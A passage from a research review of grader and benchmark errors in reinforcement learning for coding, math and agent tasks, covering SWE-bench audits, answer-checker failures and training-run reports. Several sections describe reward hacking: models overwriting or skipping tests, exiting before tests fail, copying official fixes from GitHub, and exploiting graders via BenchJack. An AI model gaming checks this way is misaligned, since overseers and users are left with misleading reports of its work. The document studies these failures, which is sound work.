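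Other graders failed at very different points in training. The runs that collapsed into empty answers mostly did so within about 170 steps, while the logic checker's reward diverged from the stricter check at about step 250. The fine-tuned judge failed at about step 450, so Huang and colleagues would have seen nothing unusual if they had stopped at step 400. Step counts from different studies aren't directly comparable because the number of attempts per step varies.

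Stronger policies may also find more loopholes. Huang and colleagues expect them to find some in the untrained judge that held up in their experiment. The results for GPT-5-mini suggest the same, though more reasoning at test time is not equivalent to a larger model in training. Zhang limits the claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short programming tasks.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns longer tasks. An agent that edits a whole repository has many more ways to satisfy a weak test than a model that writes one function. Gupta and Joshi found no controlled study of how grader errors affect training on such tasks, only audits of the weak tests in SWE-bench Verified and similar sets.

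## Audits of software-engineering tasks

No controlled training study has used whole repositories, so the evidence about grader errors in these tasks comes from audits, in which engineers or language models inspect the tasks. Most audits have covered SWE-bench and its successors. Developers use these benchmarks to test finished models, but training environments for coding agents use the same format, as Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*.

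### How a SWE-bench task is built

SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on an issue (a user's report of a bug or missing feature) and the pull request that resolved it. A pull request is a set of changes that a contributor proposes and the project's maintainers review. The pull request's new code becomes the gold solution, and its tests become the grader.

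As in the date-parsing example, the grader runs two kinds of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) calls them FAIL_TO_PASS tests, which should show whether the issue is fixed, and PASS_TO_PASS tests, which should catch damage to other features.

With this method, nobody has to write a grader. However, the contributor wrote the tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. OpenAI later observed in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that such tests don't define what every correct solution must do, so they can be too strict or too weak.

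### A task that rejects correct patches

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. The issue is a request for pyreverse to read type hints, so that a diagram can show, for example, that an argument holds a string.

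The contributor who fixed the issue put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`. An official test file imports that function by name, but the issue does not mention it.

Suppose a model makes pyreverse read type hints correctly but names its function `read_type_hint`. The test file imports `get_annotation`, which doesn't exist, so Python stops with an import error before running any tests. The grader counts all the tests in the file as failures and gives the patch a 0.

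In a training run, most groups of attempts at this task would score all zeros, as if the task were unsolvable. If all eight patches in a group were correct but only one happened to use the right name, GRPO would reinforce that one and push the policy away from the other seven.

### The 2024 review behind SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI knew about such problems when it adopted SWE-bench. In one task, the issue is about a setting in the scikit-learn library that has no effect. The test requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words contributors chose in a discussion the model can't see.

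OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench problems, with three reviewers for each. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how likely the FAIL_TO_PASS tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a problem if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major flaw.

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had reviewers check problems from SWE-bench. They flagged 38.3% for unclear issue descriptions and 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the problems and chose 500 from the rest, keeping as many of the longest tasks as possible.

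The 68.3% removal rate overstates the share of unsolvable tasks, because one reviewer's concern was enough to remove a problem. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. If it had never passed a removed problem, its score would have risen to about 50%. The two scores imply that it passed roughly 8% of the removed problems. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so a shift toward easier tasks doesn't fully explain the increase.

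Neither review question covered whether the tests would accept a wrong solution, so reviewers could report this problem only in a free-text comment.

### The tasks that strong models kept failing

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, invalid tasks among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Also applying the rate to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%, and they gave a final estimate of 5–10%.

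In February 2026, OpenAI published a larger audit. It covered 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. They found that 82 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible:

- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests demanded specific implementation details, as in the pylint task.
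- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests checked for features that the issue didn't request. One pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two.
- The remaining 7 tasks (5.1%) had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is still well above Brand and Denain's range. Part of the difference comes from sample size, since their 35% rate applied to 138 tasks would give 9.7% of the benchmark. The rest arises because OpenAI's reviewers judged a larger share of the tasks flawed.

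OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, which o3 solved consistently. Few of these are likely to have tests that reject most correct patches, unless o3 had memorized the official fixes. Their tests could still accept incorrect patches.

Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's review, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. The page also repeats the earlier 5–10% estimate. Epoch AI's own evaluations leave out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems, for example because their tests need network access.

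Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified* reports that the original SWE-bench team takes a milder view and puts the highest realistic score at 87–95%, which would leave 5–13% of tasks out of reach. According to the SWE-bench website, reviewers made sure the tests were correct and the tasks solvable.

### Passing from memory

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests for the web framework Django require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of Django and added it because hidden tests might check for it.

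OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced official fixes or exact details of some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not how much this raised their scores.

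A model that remembers the fix for a broken task can pass it, which makes the task look sound. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 25 and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers judged flawed. The score alone can't show whether the model remembered the fixes, guessed what the tests required, or passed tasks that the reviewers had judged too strictly.

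The same problem would arise if developers trained on these tasks. On the pylint task, a policy that remembered the name `get_annotation` would earn the reward, while one that wrote an equally good patch without that name would not. GRPO would then reinforce recall, and the reward curve would rise as if the policy were getting better at fixing code.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Scale AI had also tried to prevent these flaws. *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that a professional engineer reviewed every problem, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that the problem was solvable.

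The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of these tasks. An automated filter analyzed the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which helped them tell whether a missing detail could be inferred from the project's conventions. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) broken.

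In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. They formed a view from the problem statement, tests and gold solution before they saw the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. Some tasks had overly strict tests, some had prompts that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, and some had tests that covered too little of the requested feature. The two reviews differed most on this last problem. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, engineers chose poor coverage more often than any other label, while the agents and researcher found it in only 4.1%.

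The ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The service had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

### The benchmark developers' reply

Scale AI responded by building a revised set, SWE-Bench Pro V2, with Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. The table counts each of these tasks once, under its main defect.

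| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Faulty grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work passes |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
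| Other | 15 | 6 | – |

The 480 changed tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures count different things. Just over half of the 480 had problems with the grading setup, which OpenAI's four categories don't cover. Many of the repairs to these tasks only narrowed a script that had been running a project's whole test suite. The problems that match OpenAI's categories most closely are missing requirements, contradictions and incomplete tests, which together account for 190 tasks, or 26%. That is close to OpenAI's figure, although the two sets of tasks may differ.

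Dan and colleagues also found that, with network access, one leading model copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

On the revised set, Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4% of tasks, and at least one model passed every task. These results show that the tests can be passed, but not whether they reject wrong patches. The engineers discarded nearly all the tasks they had identified as having incomplete tests, but they did not write new tests, so any weak tests they missed remain in the set.

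### Wrong patches that pass

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for the opposite error by trying to get wrong patches through the tests. The main sample was 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A language model received the issue, the FAIL_TO_PASS tests and the first 30 lines of the gold solution, and wrote up to three patches designed to pass the tests without fixing the issue.

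With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, at least one patch passed on 14 tasks, so the first version of the paper reported that 28.6% of tasks accepted wrong patches. Rajan later compared the patches with the gold solutions and found that the attacker had written only the correct fix on three of those tasks. The corrected figure is 11 tasks, or 22.4%.

For this comparison, Rajan had another model write a script that ran the attacker's patch and the gold solution on 6 to 12 inputs. The table shows the results as shares of the 49 tasks, averaged over three runs for the newer attacker.

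| Attacker | Any patch passes | Passing patch behaves differently from the gold solution | Difference appears on a case the issue describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without the gold solution | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Some of the passing patches were plainly wrong. One Django issue concerns binary data in a wrapper called a memoryview. The test checks for the bytes that spell "memoryview", and one patch passed by returning that word for every wrapper, whatever it contained. Other differences are harder to judge, because a patch can behave differently from the gold solution and still be a valid fix. The last column is therefore the stricter measure.

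The sample is also narrow because Rajan took the first tasks in the dataset's order, and all 49 come from Django and the astronomy library Astropy. For R2E-Gym, a set built for training, the result was 2 to 4 of 16 usable tasks. Rajan had stored only excerpts of those patches and so could not run the comparison on the two doubtful cases.

### How often ordinary attempts pass wrongly

Rajan's attacker was instructed to cheat, which an ordinary policy may never do. To see how often wrong patches pass without such instructions, Rajan checked the solutions used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model. Its developers had kept these solutions because they passed the tests.

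Of 873 solutions whose code differed from the gold solution, 19.4% gave a different result on a case the issue described. A language model reviewed these solutions and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The share rises to 10.5% if it includes every solution that either of two model reviewers judged wrong. The same check on R2E-Gym's fine-tuning data gave 5.4%. No person labelled any of these cases.

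These rates are close to what Chuyifei Zhang found on short Python problems, where about 7% of rewarded attempts were wrong. Most of the wrong patches may have been ordinary mistakes, but some were deliberate tricks. One patch checked for the test's random seeds and returned the answers from a hard-coded table.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than many projects apply. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had project maintainers review patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them. But maintainers may reject a patch that fixes the issue, so a rejected patch isn't necessarily a false positive.

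### Do models score higher on the weak tasks?

If models benefit from weak tests, they should pass weakly tested tasks more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Rajan tested this with the results of 134 public SWE-bench submissions. In the first version of the paper, submissions passed the 14 flagged tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than the others, and 123 of the 134 had a higher pass rate on the flagged tasks.

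This evidence is weaker than the number of submissions makes it look, because all 134 attempted the same 49 tasks. If the flagged tasks happened to be easy for some other reason, almost every submission would show the gap. Rajan therefore drew random sets of 14 tasks with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the flagged ones, and 8% of these sets had a gap at least as large. Removing the three tasks that had accepted only the correct fix cut the gap to 7.6 points, and 25% of random sets had a gap at least that large.

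The newer attacker's 28 tasks gave a gap of 28.6 points, which random sets matched on difficulty almost never reached. But the attacker could get a patch of any kind past the tests on only 32 tasks, including all 28 of these. The other 17 tasks probably include some with tests so strict that almost nothing passes, and models score badly on those whether or not they cheat. Grouping the tasks by whether the attacker could pass them at all gave almost the same gap, 27.1 points.

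Most of the correlation therefore arises because models do better on tasks whose tests can be passed. When Rajan pooled three attacker runs and drew random sets with the same share of passable tasks, only 1.4% of these sets had a gap at least as large as that of the weak tasks. This suggests that weak tests raise scores somewhat. However, 35 of the 39 passable tasks accepted a wrong patch, so the comparison depends on the four that did not. Inspecting the submissions' own passing patches would give more direct evidence.

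### Sampling and disagreement

The errors OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified were mostly overly strict tests, partly because it examined tasks that a model kept failing, and weak tests seldom make a model fail. Rajan looked for patches that pass, which can't reveal tests that reject correct work. The 16.4% and 22.4% shouldn't be added together, because the first is a share of all 500 tasks, the second comes from 49 tasks in two projects, and the same task could have both errors.

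When a pull request includes work unrelated to the issue, its tests can reject correct patches or accept incorrect ones. Correct patches fail the SymPy task because its pull request also fixed other issues. In a more recent set of training attempts, Rajan found two tasks where the tests checked only the unrelated work, so a patch that ignored the issue earned full reward.

Automated filters can also miss broken tasks. OpenAI's reviewers looked only at the 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that the filter had flagged, so they would not have seen flaws in the other 445. When Dan and colleagues reviewed their whole set before release, they added missing requirements to 94 tasks that their final round of automated audits had not flagged.

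People also disagree about what counts as broken. None of the three reviewers in 2024 rated the pylint task as seriously flawed, since OpenAI would have removed it if one had. Olivia Watkins, an OpenAI researcher, told Latent Space that such flaws are much easier to spot next to a capable model's best attempt. Brand and Denain counted a task as invalid because the issue mentioned errors with negative hours while the tests also checked negative minutes, but another reviewer might expect a good engineer to fix both. Flags from language models are no more certain. Dan and colleagues' engineers rejected them on 45 of 200 tasks.

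Repairing a task and rerunning it can settle some of these disputes. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a security scanner has to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the test expects "Sample" for a file called Sample.app, but the instruction didn't include the rule that the .app extension should be removed. No model passed. Dan and colleagues added that rule to the instruction without changing the test, and all five systems they ran then passed.

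They report similar results for 18 tasks that every model setup had failed before the instructions changed. All the leading systems now pass 15 of them. The added text gives models more help, but the new passes also show that the earlier failures on these 15 tasks came mainly from missing information rather than a lack of coding skill.

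## Audits of answer keys, answer checkers and agent benchmarks

Outside software engineering, a grader usually compares an attempt with a reference, such as an answer key, the expected state of a database or a formal statement to prove. Audits have found errors in both the references and the comparisons.

### Wrong answer keys

Gupta and Joshi cite a 2023 study that found errors in 11% of the reference solutions for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They also report that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions in which individual steps are rated.

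Later corrections affected larger shares of the problems. Zhu and Kang corrected 62% of the examples they sampled from the text-to-SQL set BIRD. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. Errors can be in a problem's wording as well as its answer, so the share of wrong answer keys may be lower in both cases.

A grader with a wrong answer key can still get most verdicts right. Suppose a policy answers a problem correctly in 10% of attempts and gives many different wrong answers in the rest. If the key is wrong, the grader fails the correct attempts, but it also fails nearly all the others, as it should, so about 90% of its verdicts are right. Gupta and Joshi describe a training method that uses the policy's own most common answer as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of these keys were correct, but 92% of the rewards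 were correct.

This protection weakens as the policy improves. A policy that solves every problem is marked wrong wherever the key is wrong, so if 11% of the keys were wrong, its mean reward would be 0.89. The protection is also absent when the key contains the policy's most common wrong answer, as in Zhu and Kang's experiment.

### Testing checkers with rewritten answers

A checker can reject correct answers even when the key is right. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how often this happens without asking anyone to judge answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that don't change their value, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any of these rewrites that a checker rejects is a false negative. To test for false positives, Xin also made rewrites that changed the value, for example by adding 1.

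Xin tested two settings of Math-Verify, a widely used open-source library, and two other checkers. The first of these others was a string normalizer, which tidies both answers and compares the text. The second was a cascade that compares the text, then the numerical values, then the algebra.

| Checker | Accepted, supported formats only | Accepted, all rewrites | Main cause of failure in supported formats |
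|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer | 95.2% | 87.0% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | No verdict |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting (default) | 79.9% | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 41.7% | Spaces and punctuation |

Xin describes the scores, which range from 53.8% to 95.2%, as results on identical inputs, but each score leaves out formats that Xin judged the checker was not meant to handle. The third column, calculated from Xin's counts, includes those formats. The normalizer no longer scores highest there because it rejects every unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 for 1/3.

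The two Math-Verify settings gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a team could shift its reward curve by changing one option. The cascade returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent rewrites and judged the rest correctly. As with crashes, the effect on training depends on whether the trainer records a missing verdict as 0.

### How a full stop can cost the reward

One of Xin's examples shows how the default Math-Verify setting can reject a correct answer in training:

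1. The answer key contains `\frac{1}{2}`, which is LaTeX code for one half.
2. The policy solves the problem and ends its final sentence with `\frac{1}{2}.`, including the full stop.
3. The extraction step copies the full stop along with the fraction.
4. The checker compares this text with the key and returns "false". Without the full stop, it would have returned "true".
5. The trainer records a reward of 0.

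Suppose a grader rejects a correct solution because of a full stop. If the other seven attempts in the group leave out the full stop and pass, GRPO penalizes the rejected solution for its punctuation, until the policy learns to omit the full stop.

Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of this setting's failures, but half of all the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation. The setting rejected 37.2% of these and 37.5% of the rewrites of sets and intervals, which made up just 2% of the sample. Xin concludes that the main problem is simple text clean-up, not difficult mathematical notation, but notation would matter much more in a task set with many interval answers. Xin acknowledges that real models don't produce the different rewrites equally often.

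The cascade also produced systematic false positives because it accepts any number within 0.01% of the key, so 10,001 passes when the answer is 10,000. The false-positive rate on off-by-one answers averaged 16.0%, but the cascade accepted every such answer when the key was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. Counting problems often have answers this large, and off-by-one errors are typical in them.

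### Rule-based checkers outside mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested rule-based checkers on model-written answers and measured recall, the share of correct answers that a checker accepts. Recall fell to 0.78 on Skywork-OR1, a difficult mathematics set. Gupta and Joshi report a recall of 0.35 to 0.58 on general science questions.

Units and context explain some of the rejections. Huang and colleagues cite "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which are equal but share no number or word. In geometry, 0.5π and 90° can be the same angle.

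On the science questions where Huang and colleagues' checker had a recall of 0.47, even a perfect policy would get a mean reward of 0.47. An engineer who saw the reward curve level off there could easily conclude that the questions were too hard.

Recall was also lower for stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers. Huang and colleagues compared different models rather than following one through training. If recall also falls as a single policy improves, the reward curve will flatten before the policy stops improving.

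False negatives tend to cluster by question, which can make a solvable question look unsolvable, as in Xu and colleagues' runs. In a study by Xin, which Gupta and Joshi summarize, checker errors within groups of eight attempts had a correlation of 0.53, although differences in question difficulty may explain part of this.

### Agent benchmarks that reward doing nothing

An agent benchmark gives a model tools and a goal, such as changing a flight booking. The grader often checks only the final reply or the final state of the system, so an agent can sometimes pass without the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

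*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on problems of this kind. The checklist has two main requirements. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity requires that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeds. A third part covers how developers report results.

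Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They also used it to revise CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The table shows the effects they measured.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing passes the impossible tasks | Up to 38 points too high |
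| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Random test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Text matching ignores irrelevant extra content, and the model judge accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looks for a SLEEP command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
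| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |

τ-bench includes requests that an airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves it unchanged, so it passes 38% of the airline tasks without knowing any of the rules. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

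If developers trained on these tasks, a policy that gave up immediately would earn the full reward on every forbidden request and nothing on the others. On those other requests, GRPO would discourage giving up as long as some attempts succeeded, but it would have little of this effect on a policy that rarely completes a booking.

The SWE-Lancer flaw is easier to exploit. Its tests are in a password-protected ZIP archive, but an agent without the password can still list the archive's contents and replace each test with one that always passes.

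OSWorld can score agents too low. Its graders check for particular elements on live web pages, and changes to those pages broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the tested agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. That equals about 13 tasks, so their estimate implies that the agent would have solved every broken task.

### What automated audits count as a flaw

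Reviewers have to spend time applying a checklist to every benchmark and every new version. In 2026, researchers built AI systems to do much of this work. These systems check for different problems, so their results are hard to compare.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark by exploiting its flaws. A flaw is anything that could help a model score without doing the task. The agent maps how the benchmark grades attempts, searches for eight kinds of flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it. The exploit must go through the official evaluation and use only information and actions available to a model under test.

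BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks are more varied. Most flaws affected either one task or a whole benchmark. Benchmark-wide exploits were most often possible because the agent and grader shared an environment or because the grader relied on output the agent could alter.

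BenchJack's exploit passed almost every task in WebArena, where Zhu and colleagues had estimated an error of at most 5.2 points. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of loose matching and a lenient judge, while BenchJack also used reference answers that the agent could access. BenchJack's results show how much reward a deliberate attacker could collect, which may be far more than ordinary agents collect by cheating. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 leading models on tool-use tasks with script-based graders, where exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

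*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes ABA, a broader search in which an AI agent inspects a benchmark's files and containers and runs its code. The agent looks for defects such as leaks in the evaluation software, environments that have changed over time and contradictory reference answers. Rajan reports that ABA flagged over a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks. Some of these flags may be false alarms, as were many of the flags that engineers checked when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro.

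*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which compares four parts of a task: the instruction, the reference solution, the evaluation script and the environment settings. It flags any inconsistency between them as a flaw. For example, the script might require a column name that the instruction doesn't mention. Experts then decide whether each finding is a real error. Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard on two scientific benchmarks. Rajan says it mainly targets tasks that reject correct work.

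Another system, TestJack, rechecks attempts that have already passed. It writes new tests for each attempt, keeps those that the reference solution passes, and counts the attempt as wrong if it fails any of them. According to Rajan, it rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks. A new test can be unfair even if the reference solution passes it, as the pylint task shows.

Cheating has failed against some graders. Rajan had an AI agent try to cheat on 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, and the agent passed none of them.

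### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its core program, the kernel, checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches the original problem in ordinary language.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports automated checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 findings, most of them warnings about arithmetic. In Lean, dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A statement can therefore look correct but mean something different from the original problem.

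The software proved that 398 of the findings were real faults. Half of these were axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a model could "prove" a problem by citing an axiom that asserts the answer. The totals also count some problems more than once, because several versions of the same benchmark overlap, so they shouldn't be read as error rates.

One ProverBench problem shows how a wrong statement makes a task unsolvable. It concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, and defines u as y − 2x. It says that these solutions satisfy

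x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ

The source had swapped x and u on the left side of the formula. The numbers x = 1 and y = 4 show the error. They solve the original equation, since both sides equal 16, and they make u equal to 2. The source's left side is then 1 + 2√3, or about 4.46, but the powers of 2 + √3 are 1, 3.73, 13.93 and so on, so no whole number n works. The correct left side, u + x√3, gives 2 + √3, which is the first power.

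Other mistakes make a problem too easy. One formal statement included only the inequality to be proved and left out the second half of the problem, finding when the two sides are equal. An earlier version of a CombiBench problem had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof was enough.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with proven faults and tested two models on both versions. Neither model solved any of the original problems, but one solved three of the corrected ones and the other solved two. By contrast, the models they tested scored lower on a corrected version of ProofNet than on the original, because the corrections restored requirements the original had dropped. Errors that lower scores and errors that raise them can partly cancel in a benchmark's average.

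The software around the kernel can also fail. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug let the `apply?` command report success without a proof that the kernel had checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

Automatic translation into Lean adds another source of error. Gupta and Joshi describe a training system that translates a model's answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Its precision was 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

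### Which graders reject and which accept

Graders tend to reject good work when they require success to take one particular form, and to accept bad work when they check only for a sign of success. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that which way a grader errs depends on what it checks and who built it.

| Grader | More common error | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that match an answer key | Reject correct answers | A loose numerical tolerance accepts near misses |
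| Test suites | Accept incomplete work | Some tests require unstated details |
| Checks of an agent's final state or reply | Accept work that the agent didn't do | Changed websites can make correct work fail |
| Language models as judges | Accept wrong answers | Some reward models mostly reject correct ones |
| Formal proof checkers | Neither, if the statement is right | Wrong statements cause both errors |

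Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Youden's J was therefore about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model.

The reward model AceMath-7B-RM was too strict. It accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Tests written by language models can also be too strict. When Rajan asked a model to write tests that would block known exploits, the gold solution failed 61.9% of them.

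Part of this pattern may come from where researchers looked, as with the SWE-bench audits. BenchJack searches for undeserved reward, while most studies of answer checkers start from rejected answers or from rewrites of correct ones.

Error rates can also change with the model that produces the answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from the weakest model tested but only 17% of those from the strongest. They consider a similar decline plausible for graders that have reference answers, but the evidence is still limited.

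## Reports from training runs

Audits can find flaws in tasks before anyone trains on them. People who trained models in faulty environments can describe what happened to the reward and the policy's behavior during the run. Their accounts cover longer tasks than the controlled experiments do, but most describe a single run.

### Two cases from 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI described a training run in which a reasoning model learned to pass coding tests without solving the tasks. One shortcut ended the program before the tests could fail, and another made the test framework skip them. Both shortcuts worked across many tasks. OpenAI found such cases by having a second model read the first model's written reasoning, where it often stated its plan openly.

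A month earlier, the Japanese company Sakana AI had announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, which are programs for Nvidia's chips. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code, but outside programmers found that one of the kernels was slower than the code it replaced. Sakana then acknowledged a flaw in its evaluation that let some kernels pass the correctness check without doing the calculation, by reusing memory that already held the correct result.

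Sakana's system searched for better kernels by generating many candidates and building on those with the best scores, without updating a model's weights. Selecting for high scores was therefore enough to find the flaw, even without reinforcement learning.

### 305 fixes in one training run

The most detailed account is an appendix to *Avalon-M1*, a report by the company General Reasoning on a model with 120 billion parameters. The model works as a team of agents in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists. All the agents use the same weights and share one reward. General Reasoning trained the model for 200 steps in 147 environments, which included software projects, trading simulations and games. It built most of the environments and took others from public releases.

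The engineers checked the environments before training and audited rollouts every one to three days during the run. They merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories. The table shows how many repositories needed at least one fix for each of the main problems. A repository can appear in several rows.

| Problem | Example | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | An error message reveals the correct answer | 60 |
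| Failures that end a session | The server stalls or memory runs out | 49 |
| Misgrading and broken tasks | The reference is wrong, or no attempt can pass | 34 |
| Interference between agents | Two agents change a shared file at once | 24 |
| Hidden results and false alarms | A security check blocks an honest program | 23 |
| Constant-answer floors | One fixed answer earns much of the score | 16 |
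| Delegation | A program that should be new calls an existing tool | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The repository's history contains the fix | 14 |
| Reward design | Passive play earns as much as active play | 11 |
| Failures of model graders | The grader replies without a verdict | 11 |

Nearly all the public environments had problems at first. R2E-Gym included tasks with empty problem statements, and 982 tasks in TMax-15K lacked the reference programs they needed. SWE-rebench V2 listed the hidden tests by name, with their results, after every failed submission.

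The engineers found many of these kinds of problems in rollouts rather than in code review. The counts give the number of repositories with a problem and don't measure its effect on reward. For example, an answer leaked in an error message changes the reward only if the policy uses it.

### Copied fixes and stored answers

General Reasoning measured how much reward went to sessions that looked up the solution in OpenSWE, a set of bug-fixing tasks. The repositories originally contained their full history, including the official fixes, until engineers removed everything after each task's starting point. In a later audit, 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead.

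The 24 sessions that used GitHub had an average reward of 0.58, while the other 42 averaged 0.05. The mean over all 66 was therefore about 0.24, and the GitHub sessions earned about 87% of the total reward. Some of the difference may be due to the two groups working on tasks of unequal difficulty. Even so, the overall mean would have been a poor measure of how well the policy could fix these bugs.

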